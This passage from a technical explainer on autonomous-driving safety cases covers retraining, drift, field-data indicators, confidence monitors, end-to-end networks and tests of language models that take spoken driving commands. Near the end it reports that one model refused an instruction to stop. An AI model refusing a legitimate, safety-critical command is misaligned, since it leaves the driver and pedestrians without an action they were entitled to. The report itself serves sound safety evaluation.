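Crash statistics are better evidence than a miss rate in one respect, because they measure harm directly. But they describe the whole vehicle, with the software it had at the time, in places where it has already driven, so they can't replace the perception branch of an assurance case for a new city or a new software release.

### Which nodes a change reopens

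A safety case describes one version of a system in one environment. According to Chen and colleagues, a change after release requires an impact assessment, regression tests, renewed verification and validation, and an updated safety case. In the example argument for emergency braking, the nodes that need another review would depend on the change.

| Change | Nodes to redo | What can usually stay |
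|---|---|---|
| Retraining on more images | Miss rates (G6, G7) and the monitor's alarms (G9 to G11) | Running time (G3), if the network has the same structure |
| New city | Operating conditions (C1), representative test images (G4), label audit (G5), miss rates and alarms | Running time |
| New camera | Representative images, label audit of the new images, miss rates and alarms | Operating conditions, if the camera works in all of them |
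| New computer in the car | Running time and the timing of alarms (G10) | Miss rates, if the outputs are identical |
| Drift | Representative images and every goal that relies on them | Running time |

Retraining is the most frequent of these changes, and its effects are easy to underestimate. Two versions of a detector can each miss 10 of the same 10,000 pedestrians, but not the same 10. The miss rate is unchanged, but the 10 people the new version misses might all be wheelchair users, so developers should compare the two versions person by person.

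They also need new test images for each version. G6 requires 6,000 encounters, so a company that retrained every month would need 72,000 a year, each with audited labels.

Drift is harder to manage because nobody decides to make the change. People start riding a new kind of scooter, or the camera's lens slowly becomes scratched, and the test images stop representing the road. An overall miss rate can hide a drop in performance that occurs in only one situation. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes taking the situation into account when estimating the performance of safety-relevant components.

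### What field data can confirm or defeat

UL 4600 links field data to the argument through safety performance indicators (SPIs). Each SPI is tied to a claim and has a threshold, and crossing that threshold is evidence against the claim. Lagging indicators, such as the number of crashes, record harm that has already happened, while leading indicators, such as the number of low-confidence detections, should give an earlier warning.

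In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd and Heinemann (2026) tested a leading indicator on a traffic-cone detector that had found 2,334 of 2,440 cones (95.7%) before release. Their monitor checks ten frames at a time and records a violation for each frame in which the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Confidence in the performance claim rises gradually while there are no violations and falls immediately when one occurs. In a simulated drive, the detector missed several cones, probably because they hid one another, and confidence dropped sharply before slowly recovering.

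Penalising violations immediately is sensible, but the threshold is too loose for the claim. A detector that missed 40% of the cones in every frame would never cause a violation, so confidence in the claimed 95.7% recall would keep rising. The monitor also compares the detections with the true positions of the cones, which only a simulator can supply.

On the road, a missed pedestrian leaves no record if no sensor detects them and they come to no harm. The absence of reported misses is therefore weak evidence that the system detects pedestrians reliably. Late detections are easier to count. If the car first detects a pedestrian at 12 metres, engineers can check earlier frames to see whether the person was already visible at 22 metres. LiDAR can also reveal some pedestrians the camera missed entirely.

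Field data can test a claim about a rate if the number of encounters is known. A detector that misses one pedestrian in a thousand would miss about 10 in 10,000 encounters, and the chance of 16 or more misses would be below 5%. Sixteen misses would therefore be a good reason to withdraw the claim, while a single miss would not. But a single event can disprove an assumption, for example when someone crosses a road where the case assumes that nobody does.

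Herd and Heinemann suggest starting data collection or retraining only when a drop in confidence persists, so that the developer doesn't react to every fluctuation. This is reasonable for retraining, but if the car misses a child in front of it, the operator should restrict the service before waiting for more data.

### When one network replaces the detector

An end-to-end network plans a path directly from camera images. Some, such as UniAD, still produce boxes around other road users as an intermediate step, but the path also depends on internal features that the boxes don't capture. The network might draw a correct box around a pedestrian and still plan a path that hits her, or it might steer around someone it didn't box. A low miss rate therefore no longer supports the claim that the car brakes in time.

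Much of the case would still apply after the change, including the description of the ODD, the limit on collisions and the track tests with dummies. The developer would have to replace the detector's miss rate with results for the whole car. Supporting Krook and colleagues' limit of one collision in 100,000 incidents would take about 300,000 incidents without a collision. The developer would need these results for each version of the network, because even retraining to improve lane keeping could change how the car reacts to pedestrians.

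Published evidence falls far short of this. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey from August, finds that the evidence still consists mostly of benchmark results, and predicts that practical systems will need separate mechanisms to monitor or constrain the network. *Argus* (2025) presents such a mechanism, which takes over when it detects a hazard. In tests with three end-to-end systems, including UniAD, it prevented 64% of safety violations.

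A safeguard of this kind also needs the pedestrians' locations. If it has its own detector, the developer still needs a component-level case, now for the safeguard. If it relies on the network it supervises, both may miss the same person.

For an end-to-end system, Chen and colleagues, who include an engineer from the self-driving company Wayve, replace the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe with the claim that it meets all its requirements, and add a side claim that these requirements are complete and correct. They then divide the argument by phase of development instead of by technical component, and divide each phase by factors such as people, tools and methods. This gives a large project a thorough checklist. But it makes process evidence very prominent, and showing that the requirements are complete remains as hard as it was for the detector.

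*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* develops argument patterns for driving models that process language, using one called SimLingo. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, by researchers from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, considers carmakers that buy a general-purpose language model and control neither its training data nor its training. These carmakers can't produce the evidence about training data that ISO/PAS 8800 expects.

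The researchers gave 30 spoken driving commands to each of four models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. One model refused an instruction to stop. Some answers arrived in less than 0.1 seconds, but some models that are stronger at other tasks took many seconds. At 30 km/h, a car travels 25 metres in three seconds, which is longer than the braking zone in the example argument. The models interpreted speech and did not look for pedestrians, so the experiment provides no evidence about perception. It does suggest that a carmaker should fix the model's version by contract and treat every update from the supplier as a retrained network.
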